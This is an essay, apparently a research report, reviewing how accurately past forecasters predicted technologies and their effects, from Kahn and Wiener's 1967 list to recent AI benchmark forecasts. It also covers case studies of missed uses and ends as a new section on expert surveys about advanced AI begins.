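Published hit rates for long-range forecasts vary widely, and much of the difference depends on who grades them. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 3 meaning "Not Yet". About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

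The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining, which Project Plowshare was then testing. The rule was strict enough that a forecast rated 2 by six experts and 3 by the other two would have failed with an average of 2.25, although three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true.

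Kott and Perconti used more lenient criteria. Ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, taken from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. A technology counted as available if a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts earned partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. By Kott and Perconti's count, 89% of the forecasts had pointed to a promising line of research.

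Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which plans its work around such forecasts, so they had some interest in finding them accurate. Their list also includes nearly opposite forecasts, one of which was almost certain to be scored as correct. One forecaster predicted that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two others predicted an aircraft laser that could destroy enemy planes.

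Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the stated year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2020, that means between 2014 and 2026. If the predicted device arrived in 2010, the forecast would fail under this rule but succeed under Kott and Perconti's, which requires only that the device exist by 2020.

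Scores for individual forecasters vary even more. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* summarises a review that found about 80% of H. G. Wells's predictions of 1901 "at least partly" right. The reviewer had picked Wells because his forecasts were remarkable, so we can infer little from the figure about other writers of 1901. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil have credited him with an 86% success rate, but a sceptic who checked the list they relied on put the rate at 7%.

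Karnofsky assessed Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction, to try to avoid selecting people whose predictions were known to have come true. Arb Research searched 475 files, covering about a third of their non-fiction, and Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their telephone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

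A reader objected that the selection might still favour good forecasters, since science fiction that ages badly is less likely to become a classic. Readers also challenged individual grades. Heinlein had predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb Research had marked this correct. After a reader complained that it should be a miss, the researcher who had collected the data changed the grade to ambiguous. Karnofsky had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he wanted to show that long-range forecasting isn't hopeless. He concedes that others might judge the same predictions more harshly.

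Vague wording causes many disputes over whether a forecast came true. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for a grant-making foundation, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that he could learn little from the existing studies. One 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. A 1972 forecast was more specific, putting carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so a strict grader would mark the forecast wrong although it was off by only 3%.

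Past forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, though Kahn and Wiener partly did. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their main list of 100 innovations, and they described 25 further innovations as less likely. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) converts their odds for those 25 into probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have considered the main hundred more than 83% likely.

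If Kahn and Wiener had put 90% on each of their hundred predictions and 45 had come true, their Brier score on the halved scale would have been 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Muehlhauser also considers a reading in which "very likely" meant as little as 65%, but their score would still have been about 0.29. Karnofsky thinks that getting 40% to 50% of interesting predictions right is respectable, and that past forecasters' main fault was presenting their predictions with too much certainty.

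### Computers were easier than machines

Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than forecasts about physical technology in more than one study. When Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, communication and command scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on whether half-right forecasts count as right.

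Albright attributes the greater accuracy of computing forecasts to the fact that computer parts were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Hibernation and missile defence had no such trend to follow. Kott and Perconti found the same pattern for a later period but thought the reasons were far from obvious. The pattern concerns forecasts of what the machines can do, and forecasters who foresaw networked computers in every home still mostly overlooked the social media feed.

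### AI capabilities arrived early

By this reasoning, AI should be one of the easier fields to forecast, yet most recent scorings show that people underestimated it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people who had scored unusually well on short-range forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

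The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group of forecasters gave to four AI results that later occurred. Three of these results are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
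|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the predictions on these four questions have average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than always saying 50%. The institute chose these questions because the results were surprising, so the scores measure the size of the surprise and not the forecasters' general skill. The four results also share a cause. A model that reasons better will improve on all of them, so a forecaster who misjudged that one trend would have been wrong four times.

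The same people were too optimistic about physical technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed about 10,000.

In an earlier series of contests, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters in 2021 to predict AI benchmark scores over the following years. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts were also too low at first but had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

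Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more than most people on his forecasting panel expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

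The largest miss was in original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Each of these problems carries a million-dollar prize. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the fast progress of 2024 would last, so he often assumed a rate halfway between that and the older, slower trend.

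One large group did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and the research group Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a math benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They had volunteered through an AI newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But that half forecast no more accurately than the rest.

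Public claims by company leaders give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 had come true. The failures included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen this way can't represent the field, but they are consistent with Todd's finding that company leaders were the main group to expect too much. He estimates that what they promised in six months usually arrived in six to 18.

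### AI's effects missed in both directions

The Epoch AI review is the closest recent parallel to Wise's comparison, because the same people forecast capabilities and some effects over the same year.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Kind | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | Capability | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | Capability | 88% | 80.9% |
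| OSWorld, operating a computer | Capability | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | Capability | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Effect | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | Effect | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecast for revenue was about half the true figure, and the forecast for public concern was about three times too high. The capability forecasts were much closer, though the Cybench forecast was 20 points off. This agrees with Wise, but the table has only two effects, and the revenue question gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. With the correct $6.4 billion, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have said $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

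Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. These ratings describe what a model could help somebody do, so they fall between measures of capability and measures of social effect.

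Todd's comparison also found that customers paid for AI sooner than forecasters expected, while public reaction and the effects on the overall economy were smaller than some had feared or hoped. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the share was 5.7%. Most of them correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

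Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote the essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, before ChatGPT. He goes through it year by year, without scoring it, in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He correctly predicted that companies would make models work longer before answering and that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, but they came two years earlier than he expected.

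His worst errors were about society. He expected AI propaganda to grow so much that liberals and conservatives would be using separate versions of the internet by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about this, though he thought a hidden effect was possible. He also overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, but he denies that this shows a general tendency to overestimate progress in the physical world. The essay is well known because it aged well, and nobody has graded a comparable sample of forgotten essays from 2021.

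In 2023, Eric Schmidt wrongly forecast that false AI-generated material would make a mess of the 2024 elections, but Todd names him as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest yearly record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Its authors have graded 69 of these predictions, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count half. The authors grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict so that readers can dispute it.

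In the forecasters' analysis of their predictions from 2018 to 2024, they scored highest on industry, which includes products and adoption, with 75% on ten predictions. They scored 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so changing one verdict would move either score by up to 25 points. The industry score shows that forecasters can sometimes predict adoption well one year ahead, at least when the product already exists.

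### Expertise and time range

Wise found that general technical expertise helped forecasters slightly at best, and that expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. In the 2022 tournament, the gap between the most and least accurate groups over the 38 questions was too small to be statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. Some combination of knowledge, practice and effort evidently helps, but being a specialist added little beyond that.

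AI was a partial exception. The experts gave the four surprising results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters, who may have relied too much on how slowly most things change. Expecting slow change usually makes their forecasts more accurate. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend formula.

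Forecasts are usually less accurate the further ahead they look. Even under Fye and colleagues' rule, which allows a wider margin for longer forecasts, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking further ahead. Karnofsky cites two reviews of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 there were almost three false predictions for every true one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts also did worse at three to five years than at one or two, though Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller decline than he had assumed.

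Kott and Perconti's finding of 76% accuracy at 20 to 30 years is consistent with this because the question they asked gets easier with time. For example, a working robot scout was more likely to exist by 2020 than by 2000. They also cite a 1981 study of mental health care in which 13 of 18 forecasts for 2011 proved right, though half of the forecasts were that something would not happen. Looking further ahead reduces accuracy more when forecasters must name the year an event will happen.

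Most of the State of AI Report's misses were also errors of timing, even though its predictions looked only one year ahead. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The 2019 report marked this wrong, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

### The missing total

None of these studies reports a score for forecasts of whether a technology would leave people better or worse off overall. Kahn and Wiener's list consists of technical innovations, Kott and Perconti excluded impact on purpose, and the State of AI Report predicts events that its authors can check within a year. Among the AI questions, those about revenue come closest to measuring impact, but revenue measures what customers pay, not how a product affects them or anyone else.

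The tournament also asked about the largest possible harms, including the chance that AI or a pandemic would cause a catastrophe by 2100. Nobody can grade those answers yet, so the Forecasting Research Institute checked whether accuracy on the 38 short-range questions was correlated with views about the long-range risks. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, so the short-range scores give little reason to trust the more worried participants over the less worried ones, or the reverse.

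More of the tournament's questions are due to be scored in 2030, including one on the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work. That share is easy to measure, but a fall would be hard to interpret, because AI could cause it either by leaving people unable to find jobs or by making them rich enough to retire early.

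## What the cases share, where they differ, and why uses are missed

Studies that score many forecasts give a fair measure of average accuracy, but they seldom explain why forecasters go wrong. Individual cases are more useful for that, so the table below compares the main predictions for each technology with what happened. Political and sexual deepfakes share a row because people made both with the same software.

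| Case | Main use predicted | Main use that emerged | Harm feared | Harm that came | Benefit missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph | Business dictation | Recorded music | Less music-making at home | Lost jobs for cinema musicians | Learning distant styles from records |
| Telephone | Business calls | Business and sociable calls | Weaker home life | Interruptions | Company for people at home |
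| Nuclear energy | Cheap, abundant electricity | Deterrence and some electricity | Arms race, war, reactor accidents | Arms race, costly accidents | Low-carbon power, rarely mentioned before the 1970s |
| Recombinant DNA | Making drugs in bacteria | Drugs, crops and research of every kind | Engineered epidemics | Resistant weeds, secret weapons work | DNA evidence in court |
| Internet | Information, shopping, schooling | Socialising, video, search, shopping | Lost privacy (a few forecasters) | Lost privacy, online hostility | How much young people would create |
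| Text generators | Writing from scratch | Advice, editing, looking things up | Mass propaganda | Bulk spam, cheating, some dependence | Everyday tutoring |
| Deepfakes | Deceiving voters | Sexual images without consent | Swung elections | Sexual abuse, mostly of women and girls | Newsreaders that shield journalists |
| Generative AI at work | Replacing whole occupations | Help with parts of a job | Mass unemployment | Less freelance work for writers and illustrators | Free services that output statistics leave out |

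Predictions of the main use held up best for nuclear energy and recombinant DNA. Reactors made electricity, though far less than forecast, and bacteria made hormones. Ordinary people don't operate either technology, so a small number of governments, companies and laboratories chose the uses, and some of the forecasters worked for them. But anyone could use a telephone or a chatbot, and people used them in their private lives much more than forecasters expected. Even so, Bell predicted the telephone's first customers well, including bankers and merchants.

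People mostly feared sudden or deliberate harm, such as a war, an epidemic or a faked confession on the eve of an election. Many of the harms that came were side effects of ordinary business, such as websites full of machine-written articles published to carry advertising. But Franck and colleagues were right to fear an arms race, and Soviet biologists deliberately engineered harmful germs, a possibility the Asilomar organisers had left off the agenda.

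Every row of the table includes a benefit that forecasters missed, but this is weak evidence that they were too gloomy, because a technology with hundreds of uses will always have some that nobody listed. Strauss missed a benefit of nuclear power and still greatly overestimated its total benefit.

### Merton's explanation

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of such surprises in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), where he named five sources. People do not know many of the circumstances that affect the result, and it is often sensible to act before learning more. They make errors, especially by assuming that what worked before will work again. They want one immediate result so much that they ignore the others. Their values may demand an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can prove wrong because it changes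 the behaviour it describes.

Merton wrote about human action in general, and he stressed that an unanticipated consequence need not be bad. He also warned that people revise their stated intentions afterwards, as when a rider thrown from a horse says he was simply dismounting. Later writers on technology found more specific causes, but no single one explains all eight cases.

### A better version of the old device

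Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that people tend to see a new technology as a supplement that makes up for a weakness in an old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, people saw railways as feeders for canals, useful where the ground did not suit a waterway. Guglielmo Marconi saw radio as a telegraph for places that wires could not reach, and expected to sell it to shipping lines, navies and newspapers. A future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for broadcasting, which was Sunday sermons.

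Merton's error of habit, assuming that what worked before will work again, fits the phonograph and the telephone well. Edison designed the phonograph to do the work of a paid clerk, and managers from the telegraph business ran the telephone as if it were a telegraph. Rosenberg also calls Bell short-sighted because his 1876 patent was titled "Improvement in Telegraphy". The title is weak evidence, since two years later Bell was describing a telephone network that joined homes and cities.

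Forecasters can also model a new technology on the wrong old one. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* (Elton, 1991) divides communication services into those whose users make the content, such as the telephone, and those that deliver content made by others, such as television. Some early observers expected the telephone to relay concerts and television to connect one person with another. Companies planned videotex, an early service that displayed pages of text on a screen, as a way to deliver information, but messages between users became very important. Edison expected phonograph owners to make their own recordings, but they bought other people's. Kapor pictured home video as thousands of films to choose from, but the public started making videos. Forecasters have made this mistake in both directions, so they can't avoid it by always predicting the same kind of content.

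Elton's history of video conferencing describes a subtler mistake. Promoters assumed the technology would replace business trips, so they counted existing meetings that involved long journeys. Much of its value came from meetings that would otherwise have happened late, without key people, or not at all. Forecasters who expected chatbots to replace writers or tutors may have made the same mistake, since many people who ask ChatGPT for advice would probably not have paid anyone for it.

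Comparing a new technology with an older product sometimes leads to a correct forecast. Genentech's insulin replaced insulin from pigs and cattle, as predicted. Rosenberg points out that the laser and electricity were not obvious substitutes for anything, so such comparisons cannot explain why people missed their uses.

### Inventions that need other inventions

The laser is Rosenberg's best example of a use that depended on another invention. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, at first saw no point in patenting it, because light had never mattered to telephone calls. To see its value, they would have had to foresee optical fibre that could carry light over long distances, which the fibre available in the early 1960s could not do. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could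 carry 40,000.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of inventions. Twenty technologies form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and 40 form 780. Most pairs are useless, but a forecaster has to pick out the few that matter, and one of the technologies in an important pair may not exist yet.

Forecasters also tend to judge a device in its current form. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences rejected the gas turbine as an aircraft engine because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg is therefore lenient towards people who saw little future for the computer in the late 1940s. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a huge room, so hardly anyone would have wanted one at home.

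Both points apply to the internet. In 1994 nobody could film a scene on a telephone and post it over a mobile network, so people who predicted home-made video had to assume several inventions at once. The points also apply to nuclear weapons, because Franck and colleagues could not easily have counted on submarines that would make a surprise attack less tempting. But they do not explain why experts overlooked sociable calls, which needed only a telephone, or sexual deepfakes, which people were making from the day the software got its name.

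### Users as inventors

Much invention happens after a product is sold. In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), Eric von Hippel quotes a windsurfer who was jumping off waves in the mid-1970s. Riders came off their boards in mid-air and hurt their feet and legs. He remembered a small experimental board with footstraps, tried jumping with it, and discovered that he could control his flight. Von Hippel considers the evidence very strong that users often develop and modify products themselves, although most people expect manufacturers to do it.

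Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, applied a similar idea to computers in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He called a technology "generative" if a wide range of people can build on it without permission and so produce changes that its makers did not expect. It does this best if it saves a lot of work, suits many tasks, is easy to learn, is easy to obtain, and lets people pass on their improvements. A personal computer does well on all five, while a toaster does well on hardly any. Zittrain warned that this openness also lets in viruses and spam.

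With both deepfakes and ChatGPT, users did some of the inventing. Hobbyists, not a company, turned face-swapping software into an app that anyone could use, and people were still finding new tasks for ChatGPT months after they started using it. In biology, the users who find new applications are other scientists. Alec Jeffreys, a geneticist at the University of Leicester, was studying how genes vary when he noticed in 1984 that his method could identify individuals, and police were using it within two years.

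The phonograph is an exception. Edison's machine let its owners record, while his rivals' disc machines could only play, and the disc machines won the market. Openness may make a technology's uses more varied without determining which use becomes the largest.

If people discover a technology's uses by using it, asking them beforehand will not help much. Elton found no evidence that surveys of potential users helped predict demand. Field trials did little better, and even the few that found real demand did not lead to wide adoption.

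### Whose harms get noticed

People notice the harms that threaten people like themselves. At the 2019 hearings on deepfakes, politicians and security specialists worried about elections and foreign governments. The early warnings about sexual images came largely from women, some of them victims. In the debate over recombinant DNA, biologists asked how to run the experiments safely, but it was the mayor of Cambridge who asked why anyone would run them in a crowded city.

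Current research has the same weakness, as the researchers acknowledge. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects harms of AI from discussions on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so it probably understates harms to older people, women and people who don't speak English. The paper adds that labour economists, for example, might have picked out different harms from the same posts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 risks, but each rated only the risks in their own field, which they may be unusually worried about. The specialists were 68% male and were not chosen for their forecasting record.

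People also tend to think that others are easier to fool than they are themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the "third-person effect" in 1983. Sacha Altay, one of the sceptics of 2023, had already found with Alberto Acerbi that this belief was the best predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation. The effect probably inflated the fear of political deepfakes, since people expected them to fool other voters, though deepfakes did fool many viewers in experiments.

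The belief can lead people to miss a harm as well as exaggerate one. Weizenbaum's secretary grew attached to his program even though she knew how simple it was, which contradicts the idea that only naive people grow attached to chatbots.

### People and institutions adapt

Forecasters often imagine a new technology but assume that everything else will stay the same. In the nineteenth century, both supporters and opponents of the railway expected it to replace horses. According to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, a short essay, the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905 because goods still had to get to the station. The essay also disputes the old prediction that better communication will reduce travel, since the two have generally grown together.

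The pandemic was a strong test of that claim. Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid workdays in 2019 and about a quarter in 2023, yet they drove about as many miles in both years.

Several harms did not arrive in the form people feared because people and institutions adapted. Telephone subscribers used calls to arrange visits, not to replace them. Hospitals ordered more scans when software made reading them faster, so they still needed radiologists. But institutions can also adapt in ways that hold a technology back. Joel Mokyr's reply to Rosenberg adds organised resistance to the sources of uncertainty, because people who expect to lose from an invention often fight it. The nuclear forecasts of 1974 proved far too high partly because of lawsuits and stricter licensing.

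How quickly people will adapt is hard to predict. Regulators banned AI voices in automated calls within weeks of the fake Biden message, while Congress took more than seven years to pass a law on sexual deepfakes. The institutions could act in both cases, but the threat to an election got their attention sooner.

### Alarm before evidence

New media regularly cause alarm before anyone has studied them. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a four-stage cycle. The public worries about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry and leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists start almost from nothing, because no general theory connects the new technology with earlier ones. Before they have useful results, another technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

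Radio raised fears about its effect on children in the 1930s and 1940s. American households owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and she compared many of them to alcoholics. Similar fears followed about comic books, television, video games and social media.

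Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, offer a psychological reason. In one of their four studies (2,454 adults in total), they described an unfamiliar technology and varied its reported age. People liked it better if they believed it was older than they were.

People alarmed by a new technology can miss its uses because they treat it as a single thing that affects everybody alike. Orben reports that researchers start with that assumption about each new medium and only later study which children do what with it. The critics who feared in the 1920s that the telephone would harm home life made the same assumption, and much of the argument about teenagers and social media began with it too.

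An alarm can be right even if earlier ones were false. Radio proved harmless, but that is weak evidence about a feed that learns what keeps each person watching. Orben has also taken part in the dispute over how digital technology affects teenagers, having published some of the best-known evidence that the effects are small. Sexual deepfakes did not follow the pattern of false alarms, because evidence of harm came first and people were not alarmed enough.

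### Forecasters' interests

Elton warned in 1991 that experts in a field may have a stake in its growth, and gave video conferencing as an example. Laboratory studies showed that seeing the other participants added much less to a meeting than companies had assumed, but the companies had already committed large sums and mostly ignored the results. Their response seems to fit Merton's idea of a strong interest in one immediate result.

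People who work on AI are more hopeful about it than the public is. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, the figures were 56% and 17%. Specialists' vested interests or their knowledge may explain the gap, and a survey can't separate the two.

Self-interest may help explain the forecasts for the phonograph and nuclear energy. Edison was selling dictation machines when he said his forecasts had come true, and the Atomic Energy Commission had the job of promoting the reactors whose growth it predicted. But an interested party can still be right. Deeptrace sold software for detecting deepfakes and had an incentive to stress threats to companies and governments, yet its own count showed that the main problem was pornography.

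Experts' interests can also lead them to exaggerate danger. The specialists in the 2026 study of AI risks volunteered for it, and its researchers suspect that volunteers worry more than their colleagues do.

### Unforeseen and neglected uses

Some missed uses were unforeseen, in that no serious forecast had named them. Others were neglected because the leading forecasters gave them little weight, even though someone had named them or was already doing them. Forecasters can find neglected uses by reading and listening more widely, but unforeseen uses may appear only once people can use the technology.

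| Missed use | Earlier notice | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked social feeds | Only the idea of a personal front page | Unforeseen |
| DNA evidence in court | Apparently none at Asilomar | Unforeseen |
| Recorded music | Fifth on Edison's list | Neglected |
| Sociable telephone calls | Managers were complaining of them by 1909 | Neglected |
| Chatbots as companions | Weizenbaum in 1976 | Neglected |
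| Essays written by chatbots | A phrase in the GPT-3 paper | Neglected |
| Sexual deepfakes | Already common when the forecasts began | Neglected |

Forecasters had imagined five of the seven missed uses but neglected them. The seven are prominent examples, not a random sample, and early mentions are easier to find for uses that later became famous. Still, the proportion suggests that forecasters missed more by ranking uses badly than by failing to imagine them. The unforeseen uses were missed mainly because they depended on later inventions or were invented by users. Forecasters' interests and their narrow range of worries explain more of the neglected ones.

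Whether a use was missed depends on what counts as a mention. Readers of *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued over Murray Leinster's story "A Logic Named Joe" (1946). Leinster imagined networked home computers that answer spoken questions, and one of them starts helping people with anything they ask, including how to get rid of a wife. One reader called this a prediction. Others answered that magazines printed so much science fiction that a searcher could find a match for almost any invention. Their argument is better, because a reader in 1946 could not have picked Leinster's story out from the rest. Weizenbaum's warning is different because it was well known in the field and reported, in a book about computers, something he had seen people do.

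### Asking people to foresee AI harms

Several experiments have tested what people overlook when asked directly. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. About half read only how someone was using Waso and said what could go wrong. The others also read about a failure and judged how likely it was. In one scenario, a person asks for fun places to visit nearby, and Waso gives them a stranger's name, email address and phone number.

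Participants knew a great deal about failures that appear on the screen, such as false statements, but were often unaware of failures that begin with the developer, such as collecting personal data without good reason. Similarly, OpenAI's staff in 2019 tested whether readers believed fake articles, which they could measure in an afternoon, but did not test for attachment, which takes weeks to develop.

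Members of the public think of some harms that the early technical reports neglected. *Particip-AI* (2024) asked people to suggest future uses of AI and how each might do harm. Among harms from misuse and unintended effects, social and psychological harms were the most common (35.3%), followed by economic ones (32.5%). Mental harm alone accounted for 12.2%, almost as much as misinformation. ChatGPT had been popular for some time when the study appeared, so participants had experience that nobody had in 2019.

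Prompting helps developers list more possible harms. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that shows developers news of past incidents, possible uses of their application and the people it might affect. Versions of the tool helped participants anticipate significantly more harms than existing resources did, and the quality of their suggestions was about the same. Some participants refused to consider people who would never use the product, such as pupils left behind because they lack a tutoring app, even though products can harm non-users, as nudify apps do.

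Stories may also help people think of a wider variety of benefits. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people who used invented stories about medical AI with a control group, then repeated the survey with language models answering in place of people. In the repeat, the variety of benefits, measured by Shannon entropy, rose from 2.4 without stories to 4.2 with the full method. If the entropy is in bits, that is like going from about 5 equally common kinds of benefit to about 18. The human participants showed the same general pattern.

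All this research counts or sorts the harms and benefits people name, without checking which ones come true. A longer list will contain more real harms and more false alarms. A longer list would have helped the Asilomar participants, who barely discussed some of the largest consequences of their work, but it would have done little for Edison, who had music on his list and ranked it too low.

### How much is hindsight?

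The failures may look obvious only because we know what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who are told how a historical event ended consider that ending more likely than people who aren't told, and mostly don't notice the influence. Rosenberg called it a "mistaken conceit" to laugh at earlier generations, and he doubted that we would do much better.

Famous blunders also get exaggerated when people retell them. IBM's head supposedly predicted a world market for about five computers. The line seems to come from a 1953 remark by his son, who said the company had expected to sell five of one model on a sales trip and had sold 18. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* repeats the story that Ken Olsen, who founded the computer company DEC, saw no need for home computers. Olsen later explained he had meant a central computer that would run the whole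 house.

Rosenberg chose his examples from inventions that succeeded, which makes doubters look foolish. Mokyr mentions that 70% of new supermarket products are gone within a year. Someone who dismissed all of them would be right most of the time, but historians would not write about those correct predictions.

The objection is strongest against criticism of the forecasters who missed ranked feeds in 1994 or the laser's future in telephony, because what those uses depended on did not yet exist. It is much weaker for the neglected uses, where the evidence dates from before the outcome. Edison wrote down his own ranking, a telephone manager counted the "idle gossip" in 1909, and Deeptrace published its count of deepfakes while Congress was still discussing elections.

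## How far the record should lower confidence about advanced AI

Advanced AI usually means systems that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work. Many people have forecast its net impact, and nobody can yet check whether they are right, but the record of earlier forecasts is relevant to how confident they should be.

### What experts and the public expect

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, the largest such survey they knew of. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to say how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the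 worst.

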